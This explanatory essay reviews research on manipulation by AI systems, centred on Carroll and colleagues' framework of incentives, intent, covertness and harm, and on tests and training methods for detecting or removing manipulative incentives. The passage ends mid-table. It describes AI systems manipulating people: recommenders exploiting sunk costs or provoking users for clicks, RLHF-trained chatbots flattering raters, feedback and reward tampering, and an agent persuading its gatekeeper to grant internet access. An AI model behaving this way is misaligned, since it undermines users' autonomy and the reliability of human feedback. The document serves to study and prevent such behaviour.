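# Characterizing manipulation from AI systems: incentives, intent, covertness and harm

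## What the paper asks and why it treats manipulation as a separate risk

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people usually place somewhere between honest argument and force. Flattery, guilt trips and peer pressure are everyday examples, and philosophers have argued for decades about what, if anything, such tactics have in common. Software now chooses much of what people watch and read, and chatbots advise them on money and health, so a good deal of influence over human choices comes from systems whose behaviour is learned in training rather than written line by line by a programmer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, asks whether such a system could manipulate people even if its builders didn't intend it to, and how anyone would tell.

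The paper first appeared as a preprint in March 2023 and was published that October at EAAMO, an academic conference on equity and access in algorithms. The published version surveys possible definitions of manipulation without adopting one, although the first preprint had proposed one.

Restricting the topic to unintended manipulation excludes many cases, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails. The usual concept of manipulation covers that case because a person has a plan, but it is harder to apply when nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the subject with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another, and who might charm her, nag her or make her doubt her own judgment until she gives in. Irving intends to change what Tonya does, whereas a video site's ranking software may influence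 viewers without anyone intending it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the open question of how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention accounts for. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post on a philosophy blog, offers one answer, which is to adopt a concept of manipulation that needs no intention and to call the algorithm itself the manipulator.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind had taken a similar approach in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), the main forerunner. They attributed the problem to misspecification, the gap between what a designer wanted and what the designer implemented, and they defined manipulation by its benefit to the agent instead of requiring intent. On their definition, a language agent's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent (for example, by raising its reward) and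 does so because the message bypassed their reasoning, gave them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or put them under pressure. The benefit condition distinguishes systematic manipulation from error. They acknowledged that this definition might be too broad, since it includes jokes and plot twists.

### Two routes to manipulation that nobody planned

The simpler way a language model can learn manipulative tactics is by imitating its training data. Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, including many sales pitches and guilt-tripping letters. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it when a prompt resembles the original setting. This does not depend on how readers react.

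The other route is optimization, in which a system is trained on people's reactions. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, and developers commonly train it on feedback such as clicks or time spent watching. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that exploits the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it. Suppose the reward is minutes watched, and the catalogue holds both short clips and a very long series. Some viewers who have watched six episodes will finish the series even if they are bored, because stopping would make the earlier hours feel wasted. The training data show only that people who started the series went on to watch a lot, but that is enough to shift the recommendations towards first episodes. This can happen without any engineer programming in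 the sunk cost fallacy and without the software having a representation of it.

Chatbots can end up in the same position through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a second model fitted to people's preferences, rate highly. An answer can earn a high rating by being right, but also by flattering the rater or sounding surer than the evidence allows. *Alignment of Language Agents* uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent manipulates a human into giving it more positive feedback. It suggests having someone other than the user do the rating, which helps only if that person can resist the manipulation too. Five years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, still lists RLHF among the training methods that may reward models for manipulating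 users.

Filtering manipulative text out of the training data should help against manipulation learned by imitation. It does much less against manipulation learned by optimization, because a system that receives feedback from people can find tactics that no text describes. Both can also occur in one chatbot, which learns a range of tactics by imitation and has some of them reinforced by optimization.

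### The four axes

Carroll and colleagues sort existing notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The video series is a convenient case for testing them.

A behaviour is incentivized if it raises the reward, or lowers the loss (a numerical measure of error), that the system receives in training, so steering viewers into the series is incentivized if it adds viewing minutes. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective, which does not imply that the system is conscious. A recommender that ranks videos by past correlations might have the incentive without the intent. It would plausibly have both if it forecast a viewer's next month under several options and picked the series because of that forecast.

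Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is a matter of degree because a viewer may know that the company wants them to watch more without knowing that its recommendations exploit their reluctance to quit a series. Harm is the extent to which the influence leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the series example, harm depends on how the viewer would otherwise have spent the evening and whether the show was any good.

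Philosophers dispute whether influence must be hidden or harmful to count as manipulation, and the axes allow either answer. In August 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* used incentives, intent and covertness as a framework for identifying the "purposefully" manipulative techniques that the European Union's AI law was to prohibit. Intent was useful there because it separates a system that manipulates by chance from one that does so systematically.

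### What the neighbouring concepts leave over

A sceptic might question whether manipulation needs to be treated as a separate risk, since there is already much research on AI systems that lie and on badly specified rewards.

Carroll and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. Some manipulation would therefore remain even if deception were dealt with. For example, a feed of true reports about plane crashes can manipulate a reader into being afraid to fly, and someone who checks the reports one at a time will find nothing wrong. The selection of reports could itself count as deception about the odds, since *Alignment of Language Agents* treats withholding a signal as a possible form of deception. But a person can know the accident statistics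 and still feel dread, and a guilt trip need not involve a false statement.

Persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation, partly because writers use the word in two ways. Carroll and colleagues treat persuasion and manipulation as separate things. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of it that subverts the target's reasoning. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if these survive scrutiny. Some cases are hard to classify under either usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic pictures of what smoking does, and dressing up for a job interview. Both work by something other than argument, and neither is obviously manipulative. The distinction also matters for measurement. A researcher who records how far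 people changed their minds after talking to a chatbot has measured persuasion in the wide sense, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately.

The philosopher Joseph Raz contrasts coercion, which removes options or makes them too unattractive to choose, with manipulation, which leaves the options alone but corrupts how a person chooses among them. Some cases are hard to classify as either, such as a companion chatbot that threatens to stop talking unless the user does as it asks. People under coercion generally know it and can complain, so a developer who watched only for threats and complaints would miss manipulation that involves neither.

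In AI safety research, reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces a system's reward. When the reward is a person's rating, manipulating that person is one way to tamper. But a system could also tamper without manipulating anyone, by overwriting the file that holds its score. It could also manipulate people for ends unrelated to ratings. For example, *Alignment of Language Agents* describes an agent that talks its human gatekeeper into giving it free access to the internet.

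The same research community uses the term "side effects" for changes that a system makes to the world while pursuing its goal. A drift in a viewer's tastes might be one. In the sunk cost example, however, the system earns its reward through the viewer's reluctance to stop, so that reluctance is not a side effect. The usual proposed remedy, penalizing a system for the changes it causes, also fits badly, because a tutoring system has to change its pupils to be useful.

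Deceptive design, also called "dark patterns", uses interfaces that push users towards choices they would otherwise avoid, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. A company chose that layout, and a regulator can look at the screen. A trained recommender has no single screen to inspect, because its selection differs from user to user and shifts as training continues. Companies blur this distinction when they let automated tests pick the most profitable layout, since the design team may not know why that layout performs best.

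### The argument for precaution

Carroll and colleagues argue that efforts to audit AI systems, improve their incentives and improve users' understanding should not wait for certainty about whether the systems manipulate people. When they wrote, researchers had no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it, so nobody could rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Such manipulation would seriously threaten human autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for themselves.

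The paper's premise that manipulation has no agreed definition still holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, there is no consensus, and some philosophers think that no definition is possible. Akbulut and colleagues describe standards for evaluating harmful AI manipulation as "nascent".

The next step in the argument is weak because it relies on nobody being able to rule manipulation out. That is a low bar for any risk, and especially for this one, because it is hard to rule out something we cannot define. The proposed remedy has a similar problem, since without a measure of manipulation, a company that changes its incentives cannot show that it has reduced manipulation. The argument is stronger if it relies on how systems are trained. Training on people's reactions rewards whatever produces those reactions, including some manipulative tactics.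 This is a reason to expect manipulation, though it is less clear how much to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation in the real world is widespread, or effective compared with what humans write, though its discussion is mostly about deliberate misuse.

The lack of a definition may also matter less than the argument implies. Anne Barnhill, one of the philosophers in the Stanford entry, holds that for many purposes it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. A regulator could then judge recommendations that exploit sunk costs without defining manipulation in general. This makes the premise about definitions somewhat less important, but it supports the conclusion by removing a common excuse for waiting.

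The appeal to autonomy also needs qualifying, because manipulation can arguably sometimes support autonomy. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, Tonya is tempted to return to an abusive partner she had decided to leave, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. This arguably increases her autonomy overall, even if it reduces it for a while. A chatbot that coaxes someone through quitting smoking might also increase that person's autonomy, but a site that maximizes viewing is unlikely to do so for its users.

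That case raises a harder objection, that useful systems also influence people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, measures that limit harm from manipulation will probably curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. One of the report's examples of persuasive output comes from an experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A developer who trained the model not to try to change people's beliefs would prevent this use along with the harmful ones.

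Carroll and colleagues could reply that they ask for little. An audit forbids nothing, and even a modest chance of serious harm can justify a precaution that demands little, so the weakness of the premise matters much less. This reply works best for auditing. Auditors need somewhere to start, and developers can at least write down the reward they used in training and hand it over. Teaching users about AI also demands little, but the same safety report finds little evidence that it protects them and notes that people who know AI well are just as easy to deceive. Improving incentives demands more. A video site that stops rewarding watch time may lose revenue, and whoever chooses the replacement has to decide between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection. The post from Cardiff University goes further and treats precaution as a duty that companies owe before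 they release such algorithms.

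## Finding the incentive and testing for intent

An auditor who knows a system's reward still has to work out which behaviour earns it. A system rewarded for clicks, for example, may get more of them by changing users' opinions, even though opinions aren't part of the reward. Researchers trace such indirect routes with a causal influence diagram, a graph of a system's decisions, the variables they affect and the utility that training pushes the system to maximize.

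### Drawing the diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a recommender as one of its main examples. In its simplest form, the recommender diagram has a decision node for the choice of post, a utility node for the user's clicks, and a structure node (the paper's term for any other relevant variable) for the user's opinions. Arrows show what affects what. One arrow runs directly from the post to the clicks, since people click on things that already interest them. A longer path runs from the post to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, since what people read can change what they will click on.

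An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable because a path runs from the system's decision through that variable to its utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains that path. The path shows that the incentive is possible, but whether it exists and how strong it is depend on the numerical values assigned to the diagram.

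For a particular set of numbers, the formal test is a counterfactual. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the system's total utility, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for what that utility would be if the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, with the system's actual decision otherwise left in place. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy and given what the system can observe when it decides,

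$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}]$$

In other words, the system's effect on $X$ makes a difference to its total all by itself.

An auditor's findings depend heavily on which nodes the diagram includes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. The platform's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A diagram that contains only recorded clicks therefore omits a cause of later clicks. It also has no node for users' opinions, so an auditor who used it would find no incentive to change them, whatever the system was doing.

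### A worked example

In this invented example, a recommender shows one user a series of posts and earns reward from clicks. A balanced post earns 0.6 and leaves the user unchanged. A provocative post earns 0.5, but it agitates the user, and every later post then earns 0.9. The table compares the two possible first posts, assuming that all later posts are balanced.

| First post | One step | Three steps | Three steps, penalty of 0.7 for the shift | Three steps, planned as if the user cannot change |
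|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Provocative | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The balanced post gets more total reward over one step, but provocation gets more over two steps (1.4 to 1.2) and three steps (2.3 to 1.8). The result changes because the time horizon is longer, with the reward function unchanged.

The counterfactual test leads to the same conclusion. If the user sees the provocative first post but is given the state of mind that a balanced post would have left, the total falls from 2.3 to 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7, so over three steps there is an incentive to control the user's state. There is no such incentive over one step, because no later click depends on that state.

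A short horizon is less safe than this suggests, because the example assumes that a post changes the user only after the click. In an article from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people usually read a post before deciding whether to "like" it. A post can therefore influence the reader's emotions and earn the system its reward in a single step.

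### Removing the incentive or hiding it

Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. A designer can remove it by taking away the actions that affect people, here by dropping provocative posts from the catalogue, or by penalizing the influence. Over three steps, provocation scores 0.5 higher than the balanced post, so any penalty above 0.5 for shifting the user makes the balanced post the better choice. The penalty has to grow with the horizon. Over ten steps, provocation scores 2.6 higher, so a penalty of 0.7 would no longer prevent it.

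Ward and colleagues note that a penalty leaves the path through the user's preferences in the diagram and, as a side effect, gives the system a reason to stop those preferences from moving away from the baseline (the course they would have taken without the system). The system might, for example, keep someone from developing a new interest.

Hiding the incentive means having the system plan as if the user cannot change. In the example, its estimate for opening with provocation is then only 1.7, so it chooses balance. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a training method. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. Political beliefs might qualify. Training then rewards only the effects of an action that don't run through the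 delicate part, so nobody has to specify which beliefs users should have. A system trained this way has no incentive to change users' beliefs or to keep them fixed.

A system that ignores its effect on users may still change them. Suppose the provocative post earned 0.65 at once instead of 0.5. The system would choose it at every step for the immediate clicks, and the user would end up just as agitated. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they call proving stability an open challenge. Experiments also can't identify the required effects beyond a single time step, so for longer horizons the designer needs assumptions about how users change.

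Everitt and colleagues suggest another way to keep changes in the user's opinions from affecting the reward. The system would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics independently of the system would keep seeing little about it. To fix that, the designer would have to separate changes the system caused from changes that would have happened without it, which is the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid.

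### Why an incentive doesn't settle the matter

A system can have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little data or because training settled on a mediocre strategy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would find the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system does it. So an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation. It isn't necessary either, because there is a tiny chance that a network with random settings could behave in a thoroughly manipulative way. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation systems learn in practice.

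Carroll and colleagues argue that reading the objective is not enough to find the incentive, because it misses manipulation learned by imitation, which comes from the training data and not from the objective. They are replying to *Alignment of Language Agents*, which suggested that an agent's objective function shows whether a person's response benefits the agent.

The training method also matters. Krueger and colleagues built a toy task in which a learner predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero. The intended solution is to predict zero every time. But a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, the learner found the intended solution. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best.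 The measure of error stayed the same, but many learners now guessed above 0.5, which worsened their current score but improved later ones.

Something similar could happen to the recommender. If it learns only from immediate clicks, it has no incentive to provoke anyone. But if a company runs many versions and keeps those with the most clicks over three steps, versions that happen to provoke users early will become more common. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the toy tasks but not in their simulated recommender.

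### Tests for intent

Carroll and colleagues use intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility, and the same paths in a diagram make both incentive and intent possible. A diagram can therefore rule out an intention to change the user's opinions, but it can't establish one.

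*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) provides one test for intent. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to bring more utility, judged by its own beliefs and preferences. Carroll and colleagues cite this definition, but it is too coarse for manipulation. By this test, a recommender that maximizes expected clicks intends to show every post it selects, whether or not the effect on the user influenced the choice.

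The same paper gives a finer-grained definition of intending to affect an outcome. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer that action were the outcome going to happen anyway. In the three-step example, suppose the user will become agitated whatever the first post is. Opening with a balanced post then earns 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.4, more than the 2.3 from opening with the provocative one, so the recommender would switch to the balanced post. By this test, it showed the provocative post in order to agitate the user.

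Whether a result counts as intended can depend on which alternatives the evaluator allows. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law and sets four conditions for directly intending a result:

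1. The system could have chosen a different action.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly. The aim is implicit if the system had an alternative that it foresaw as less likely to cause the result.

Carroll and colleagues paraphrase the fourth condition as the result being "beneficial for the system", which is stricter than Ashton's wording. The implicit version is very easy to meet. Nearly any post changes its reader a little, and some other post would usually have changed them less, so a recommender that foresees its effects will count as intending most of them. The same is true of a program that teaches mathematics. Ashton defends the clause because it reflects how courts infer aims from conduct, but concedes that a car which always minimized bad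 outcomes might never leave the garage. In practice, whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on the third condition.

The test can break down over foresight. Ashton notes that investigators can look inside an algorithm, unlike a defendant's head. But they may find no foresight there, because a model-free system learns how much reward each choice tends to bring without explicitly predicting what the choice will do. In the example, such a recommender might store 2.3 for provocation and 1.8 for balance, with no record of why.

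Criminal law also recognizes oblique intent, which covers side effects that the actor knows are practically certain to accompany the intended result. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), gives a version that doesn't require knowing the actor's utility function. It would cover a recommender that provoked users for immediate clicks while predicting that they would become agitated, but not one designed to plan as if users cannot change, because that system predicts no such effect. Any foresight in the second case belonged to the designers, and Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't excuse them.

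The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for human manipulators. In Carroll and colleagues' summary, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate. This seems to suit a recommender that pursues clicks by whatever works, but the standard helps with AI only if "reckless" can mean that nothing in the system's design makes it take account of the person. In English law, as Ashton describes it, recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, which a system that represents no risks can't do.

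*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a different kind of test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To apply this to the recommender, an evaluator would make provocative posts stop agitating users, retrain the system and see what it recommended. In the example, it would switch to balanced posts, which would then come out ahead, 1.8 to 1.7. A recommender that picks posts at random wouldn't change its behavior. Kasirzadeh and Evans use almost the same comparison in their definition, where a recommender "exploits" its power over users if it makes some recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

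This test needs no access to the system's beliefs or utility, but the evaluator must be able to alter the environment and retrain the system. The test may also detect behaviour that involves no planning. Any recommender that learned by trial and error to exploit sunk costs would behave differently after retraining among users who didn't mind quitting a series, even if it had no representation of its users. The test shows that the behaviour exists because of its effect on people. The post from Cardiff University uses a similar condition in place of intent, requiring that the behaviour exist partly because it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making.

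### Applying the tests to language models

All of these tests are harder to apply to a chatbot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires a utility function and a set of beliefs. A language model has a training objective but may not pursue it once trained, and its beliefs, if that is the right word, are implicit in billions of numbers. The alternatives to a reply are all the other texts the model could have written, so the evaluator has to choose which to compare it with, and the job example shows how much the result can depend on that choice. Ashton's third condition requires evidence that the model predicted the user's reaction. Kenton and colleagues' test would require retraining the model on real or simulated people who react differently, which few outsiders could do.

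Carroll and colleagues see some promise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. They cite evidence that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board. Finding a chatbot's predictions about its user in a similar way would be directly relevant to foresight, but a user's state of mind is much less well defined than a board position. The first preprint also mentions the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. Planning there could be evidence of intent, but the preprint advises caution because methods for explaining how models work had often failed to identify what the models were doing.

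### The definition in the first preprint

Despite these difficulties, the first preprint's definition includes intent. Under this definition, an AI system manipulates if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a human or another agent. The definition does not require harm. Because of the words "as if", an evaluator can judge the system from its behaviour, without having to show what happens inside it.

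The preprint's test cases show what its definition covers. A model trained with RLHF counts if it behaves as though it were trying to win raters over by means they don't notice. A recommender that picks posts at random doesn't count, even if it happens to show someone the perfect sequence to get them hooked, because its choices don't follow any incentive. Lookup tables, which store a fixed response to every input, are a harder case because they do no reasoning. Under the definition's "as if" wording, a table would count if its entries matched the behaviour of a manipulative system, but not if they were arbitrary. A failed attempt also counts, since a system can pursue an incentive to change someone without succeeding. Intent doesn't depend on success in Ashton's account either.

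The preprint acknowledges that its definition has a serious flaw, because any behaviour is optimal for some objective. If a system does x, we can define an objective f that equals 1 for x and 0 for everything else, and the system has then maximized f. By this reasoning, even the random recommender acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to produce exactly the effects it produced, so the definition excludes almost nothing.

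The proposed fix is to favour simple objectives. "Maximize clicks over three steps" is short and predicts what a recommender will do with new users, whereas the artificial objective has to list the system's behaviour item by item and predicts nothing new. This is a sensible way to exclude the random recommender, but it turns a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how simple an objective must be to count.

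Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the objective. This leads to the other problem that Carroll and colleagues raise, which is that an AI system's ontology may differ from ours. An ontology is a scheme of what objects exist, and it determines which nodes a diagram can have. People distinguish a user's beliefs from the user's preferences, and both from the recommender, but an AI system may not. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if that was the result, and translating between its ontology and ours could be infeasible or impossible. In the preprint's conclusion, Carroll and colleagues describe finding the correct ontology and diagram as a major challenge for applying the definition.

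The published version dropped the definition and instead describes the problems with both including intent and leaving it out. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers don't agree on one. If intent is left out, a system that was trying actions at random and just once did something covert, harmful and rewarded would count as a manipulator.

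## Judging whether the influence is covert and harmful

An auditor can look for incentives and intent in the system itself. Covertness also depends on what the affected person knows about the influence, and harm on how they would have fared without it.

### The case for requiring covertness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) is the best-known defence of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

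Their argument depends on what people do with an influence once they notice it. A shopper who knows that a countdown clock is meant to hurry them can ignore it, leave the site, or decide that the discount is worth having anyway. In each case, the shopper can take the clock's purpose into account. Someone who doesn't notice the influence can neither consent to it nor resist it, and may act for reasons they would not accept as their own.

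Susser and colleagues think a doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to manipulate anyone. They would call a psychiatrist's advertisement manipulative, however, if it were shown only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the hours when those people were likely to feel worst. The advertisement could be entirely true, but its recipients wouldn't know why they were seeing it at that moment.

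Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, and they use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence that a person is aware of is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. On this view, manipulation is possible only when the person is unaware of the influence.

### A guilt trip in plain sight

A case from Anne Barnhill is a problem for this rule. Klenk (2021) uses it in *(Online) manipulation* to argue against the covertness requirement. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels.

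Suppose Janice sees what Mike is doing and resents it. She is aware and doesn't assent, so by the rule he has coerced her. But Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. Mike hasn't done that. Janice can still use her ticket, though she would have a bad conscience and some difficult phone calls to make. So by the paper's own definition Mike didn't coerce her, and it would be odd to say that he persuaded her.

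One could reply that the guilt made going to New York unacceptable to her, but then any strong feeling could turn an influence into coercion. One could also reply that she assented by cancelling, but then people assent to nearly every influence that works on them, and the word "meaningfully" adds nothing. Susser and colleagues instead suspect that people who seem to use guilt openly are usually trying to hide it and failing, which makes it attempted manipulation. This may be right about many cases, but Mike got what he wanted, so it is strange to say he failed.

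The simplest repair is to give up the idea that every influence a person notices must be either persuasion or coercion. This would require little change to Carroll and colleagues' account, since they already define covertness as a matter of degree. Janice might know that Mike is exploiting her guilt and still underestimate how much it affects her.

### Klenk's objection and the indifference criterion

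Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that a test of hiddenness counts some legitimate influence as manipulation and misses some manipulation that is obvious. People make many decisions through mental shortcuts that they aren't conscious of, and an influence that works through these shortcuts can be legitimate. Obvious manipulation can still work, as when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and buyers like the house more even though they know why it smells that way. Similarly, subscriptions that are tiresome to cancel work on people who can see exactly what the company is doing.

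The earlier paper has an example closer to AI. Zaire, an online marketer and expert in behavioural targeting, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows who is targeting her and why, and she tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk considers this manipulation, and thinks it more troubling because her expertise didn't protect her. Someone who thinks manipulation must be covert could reply that the advertisements merely reminded Zaire of a question, or that she can't tell how much of her doubt comes from them.

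Klenk also argues against requiring manipulation to be hidden without relying on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a buyer who sees through a car salesperson's appeal to their pride has not been manipulated, and whether manipulation took place depends on how alert the buyer was. That seems to wrongly place responsibility on the buyer. The requirement also encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the people who use them.

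The obvious reply is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk thinks Susser and colleagues can't make this reply because they hold that a manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware. But they also write that attempted covertness is central, so they can say that the salesperson's attempt to manipulate the buyer failed but was still wrong. This answers the argument about alertness reasonably well, but it doesn't help with the cookies, where the influence can work without anyone hiding anything.

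Under Klenk's own proposal, first called "careless influence" and later the indifference criterion, influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions. The influencer uses some method to try to get a person to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing so. A fraudster who fakes a text message from someone's child meets both conditions, because the fraudster would use any message that worked.

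The criterion suits software because Klenk allows it to be read in terms of function, without requiring intention. If a site's "watch next" suggestion is there to keep people watching, and not to show them reasons to watch, it is manipulative. So is a design that an automated test selected because it sold the most, even if the person running the test only wanted a good website. Klenk suggests applying the criterion by comparing what the system showed a user with what it would have shown that user if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of indifference to revealing reasons.

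Klenk acknowledges that what counts as revealing reasons still needs to be worked out. The criterion is also very broad. It covers most selling, and parents who use whatever works to get small children into their coats. Klenk accepts this because, on this view, manipulation isn't wrong by definition. But Klenk also raises the risk that the criterion will classify every generative AI system as manipulative. An auditor who applied it to video sites would probably find that all those trained on watch time counted as manipulative, and would then need another way to decide which ones to worry about.

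### What has to be hidden, and how to find out

People can be unaware of several things about a system, and whether its influence counts as covert depends on which of them matters. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence was produced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which borrows a broad definition of subliminal techniques, distinguishes between being unaware of the attempt to influence, of how it works, and of its effects on one's decisions and values. Carroll and colleagues add the training process and the fact that a system is operating, and they doubt that any one choice among these will suit every context.

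A label saying "you are talking to an AI" would end covertness if people only had to know that a system is operating, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, gives reasons to doubt that it would solve the problem. Users can form close emotional attachments to chatbots they know to be software, and in one study Krook cites, some users took a chatbot for a human even though it was explicitly identified as a chatbot. Krook also points to evidence that such labels can increase trust in the system. If people instead had to understand how a system was trained, nearly every AI system would be covert, since even the designers don't fully understand how their systems behave.

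That leaves the aim and the mechanism as what might be hidden. Carroll and colleagues' definition concerns *how* a system is attempting to change someone, which suggests the mechanism. This reading fits the video site that exploits viewers' reluctance to abandon a series, since it can count the site as covert even though most viewers can guess the aim. It fits less well with software that teaches mathematics. A pupil knows the software is meant to improve their maths but doesn't know why it chose a particular exercise next, so if a hidden mechanism is enough, the software is as covert as the video site.

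Measuring covertness is also difficult. The simplest method is to ask people whether they were aware of what the system was doing, but they may be wrong about how it works, and there may be nobody who can correct them. Survey respondents also tend to agree with what a question suggests (acquiescence bias), so if a researcher asks whether a feed made them angrier, some who had never thought about it will say yes. Asking the same question of people whose feed contained no such influence would partly correct for this, by showing how many of them also say yes.

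Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring understanding instead. For example, a researcher could ask users to predict what the system will recommend next and score the predictions. This avoids leading questions, but accurate prediction is only a proxy for understanding. Someone could predict a feed perfectly from habit without knowing how it was affecting them, and Zaire would have scored very well. Klenk warns that users have a questionable record of detecting manipulation, so a model trained to avoid outputs that people label as manipulative might learn to avoid only manipulation that is easy to notice.

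### Worse off than what?

Carroll and colleagues use a definition of harm from Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off on balance without it. The definition is counterfactual, so it requires a baseline, and there are several to choose from.

The easiest baseline is the person's initial state. Zhu and colleagues count any significant change in preference as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues criticize them for this. People change all the time without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. A 2022 paper by Carroll and three co-authors therefore tries to estimate the "natural shift", or how a user's preferences would have developed without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar option in the work of Farquhar and colleagues,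 where the designer can specify a natural distribution for only the "delicate" part of the user's state.

It isn't obvious what "without a recommender" means. Suppose a user's hostility towards the opposing political party, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 40 to 55 over a year on a platform, and that we somehow know what it would have been under each alternative.

| Baseline | Hostility at the baseline | Effect of the system |
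|---|---|---|
| The user's initial state | 40 | +15 |
| The same platform with a chronological feed | 50 | +5 |
| No platform at all | 42 | +13 |
| A rival's recommender | 58 | −3 |

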